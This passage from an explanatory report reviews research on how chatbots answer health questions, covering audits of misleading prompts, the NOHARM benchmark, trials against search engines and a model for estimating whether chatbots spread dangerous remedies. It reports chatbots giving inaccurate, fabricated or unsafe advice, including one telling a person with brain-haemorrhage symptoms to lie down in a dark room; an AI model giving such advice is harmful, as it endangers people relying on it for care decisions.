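| Open-ended | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 |

Closed questions mainly made the errors less severe. Two in five answers to closed questions were still problematic, compared with three in five for open-ended questions, but only 7% were highly problematic, compared with 32%. Asking whether a remedy works may therefore be safer than asking for a list of remedies.

The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. In one, quoted by ScienceAlert, they asked which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. This is a presuppositional question, like those in the audit by Jia and colleagues. The 49.6% is therefore probably higher than the rate for ordinary health questions, although people strongly interested in alternative medicine may well ask such questions.

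Accounts of the audit disagree about Grok. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, said in its press release that 29 of Grok's 50 answers, or 58%, were highly problematic. ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree. The statistics in the paper's abstract support ScienceAlert. They include a z-score of 2.07 for Grok's highly problematic answers, where

z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

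The chatbots gave 49 highly problematic answers in total, so each would be expected to give 9.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If Grok had given 29, its z-score would have been about 7.6. A z-score of 2.07 corresponds to 15 answers, or 30%.

Even that does not clearly show that Grok is worse than the others. The abstract reports no significant difference in quality among the five chatbots overall (*p* = 0.566), and when researchers check five chatbots separately, at least one can easily stand out by chance.

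The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The first view would predict this, since the web contains many rebuttals of vaccine myths but a lot of contradictory advice on diet. But different experts graded each area, and the nutrition experts may have been stricter.

A warning to see a professional was not a reliable sign of a good answer. The press release says there were few caveats, but Ticong's counts add up to 179 of 250 answers that recommended consulting an expert. Grok gave this advice in 37 of its 50 answers and ChatGPT in 28. Meta AI refused two questions, including one about alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none.

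The models are also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. The ChatGPT entry may be a mistake, because OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT in mid-2024.

Models gave fewer bad answers to questions that were not written to mislead them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged the 888 answers that four models gave to 222 patient questions about primary care. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama 3 70B), and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across models.

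Results for later models depend heavily on the subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity on a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan diets and found potentially harmful content from all of them. Folk remedies probably resemble diets more than wrist injuries, because people often treat herbs as ordinary food and may not expect them to be dangerous.

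### Newer models and what they leave out

The latest version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) covers models up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The researchers based the test's 100 cases, from ten specialties, on questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. They also made 1,000 variants by altering facts that should not affect the advice.

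For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a medicine. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than no advice. Four clinical tools that search medical literature made the fewest errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, although the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

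If models' mistakes about remedies are also mostly omissions, the typical bad answer will correctly describe greta as a traditional powder for upset stomachs but not mention the lead. Illingworth's complaint about the four chatbots also suggests this.

NOHARM's cases differ from questions about remedies, though. A doctor wrote up each case with the relevant history, whereas a parent may not know which facts matter. The doctor also wanted a full plan for the patient, while a parent who has already decided that a powder works may only want to know how much to give. The cases do not center on a dangerous product that someone was promoting, so they are a poor test of whether a model can resist a seller's claims.

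Doing nothing is also usually safer with folk remedies and online challenges than it would have been for NOHARM's patients. Those patients had problems that their own doctors could not resolve, and many would have come to harm without treatment. But most babies with an upset stomach recover without any powder, and a teenager who ignores a stunt faces no risk from it. A model could therefore be much better than no advice in a specialist clinic but worse than no advice on a dangerous challenge.

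Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary internet search and reference works but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose. The doctors did modestly better when allowed to use AI, but they often left out good suggestions the model had made, and they still scored lower than leading models did alone.

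### Models against search engines

That study shows that a model can help people with medical training more than search does. The best trial with the general public gave a less favourable result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Participants read about a patient, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might be responsible.

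When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, and only about 43% of all choices were correct.

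The models lost much of their advantage in conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their own answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

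Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), calls chatbots "less helpful than search engines". The results don't support a claim that strong, because the comparison group could use any method rather than only search engines. That group also did about as well as the chatbot group at deciding what to do, which matters more for safety than naming the condition. The participants were imagining someone else's illness, and all three models date from 2024.

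Other work shows that a test's format can make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Its researchers tested five leading models on 17 scenarios. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when the messages resembled those of real patients than when the models were under the original test's restrictions, such as having to choose from a fixed set of answers. Researchers wrote these messages too, so the result does not show that the public would do as well.

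*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) reports a smaller trial comparing Microsoft Copilot with Google among 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants had to find health services and benefits. Copilot users averaged 68.2% and Google users 65.9%. Copilot was clearly better on two of the eight tasks, with no clear difference on the others. A trial of remedies would have to count wrong answers, but this one deducted no points for them, so someone who listed a real clinic and an invented one could still get full marks.

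*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison closest to folk remedies. It tested four search engines and seven models on 150 questions, mostly about whether a treatment works, but did not involve members of the public. The models answered about 80% correctly and the search engines 50% to 70%. Many of the search engines' failures were pages that did not answer the question, which is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that the models would lose some of their lead if members of the public asked the questions.

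The debunking trials also show that a model can weaken a false belief when researchers instruct it to, but the vaccine trials found no clear advantage over official leaflets. None of the comparisons with search or leaflets covered dangerous challenges. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was a larger study, offered to 5,960 American adults, but it compared chatbots only with one another.

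### What a count of amplification would need

To find out whether models amplify a dangerous remedy, researchers would have to estimate how many people take it after asking a model:

people who take it = people who ask × share who meet it as an option × share of those who believe it works × share of those who act

Multiplying the result by the share of users who are injured gives the number of injuries. The researchers would then need to estimate how many injuries the same people would have had without the model. For a challenge, the share who want to try it would replace the belief term.

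The table gives invented figures for 100,000 people who ask about kidney infections.

| Stage | With a model | With a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Meet brindleroot tea as an option | 2% | 10% |
| Of those, believe it works | 50% | 30% |
| Of those, drink it | 20% | 15% |
| People who drink it | 200 | 450 |

In this example the model makes the practice less common, even though its users are more likely to believe what they read. It would make the practice more common if fewer than about 44% of its users would otherwise have used the search engine and the rest would have called a pharmacist who did not suggest the tea.

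*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. These figures do not show how many people ask about dangerous remedies or stunts, or what answers they get.

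Two surveys give some evidence of what people would do if they didn't ask a model. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes an earlier survey of 2,002 American adults, about a third of whom had used language models for health questions. Of that third, 62% usually went to a search engine first, and 14% went to a model first. Many people therefore use both, and a model may correct what they have just read on a seller's page or make it more convincing. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports a survey in which 14% said they would use a chatbot instead of seeing a physician. Those people would be worse off if the chatbot's answers were less safe than a physician's.

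Belief is the best-studied factor. In the experiment reported in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people health information presented as a chatbot's answer, an online news article or a forum post. People found false information more credible as a chatbot's answer or a forum post than as an article. A false claim about a remedy may therefore do more damage when a chatbot repeats it from a news site, but perhaps no more when the chatbot repeats it from a forum, where many such claims already circulate.

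Most evidence on what people do after getting an answer consists of what they say they intend to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions in 2025 with an online symptom checker that recorded whether users said they planned to seek care. These records don't show whether users went to a doctor or took a remedy first. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that a study of self-diagnosis with ChatGPT graded the answers but did not measure misdiagnoses or delays in treatment.

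A trial that followed people until they acted would have to be large. With the invented figures above, it would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 200 and 450 per 100,000. Recruiting people who were already considering a particular remedy would make the trial much smaller, and would also include people who might decide against it after asking a model.

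Developers could measure exposure without a trial by searching their records for questions about known remedies and stunts and grading a sample of the answers. Poison centres could help measure injuries by asking callers where they got the idea. Eichenberger and colleagues similarly advise doctors to consider AI when they ask patients where they get health information. Their patient's case also shows why someone should ask to see the conversation before it is lost.
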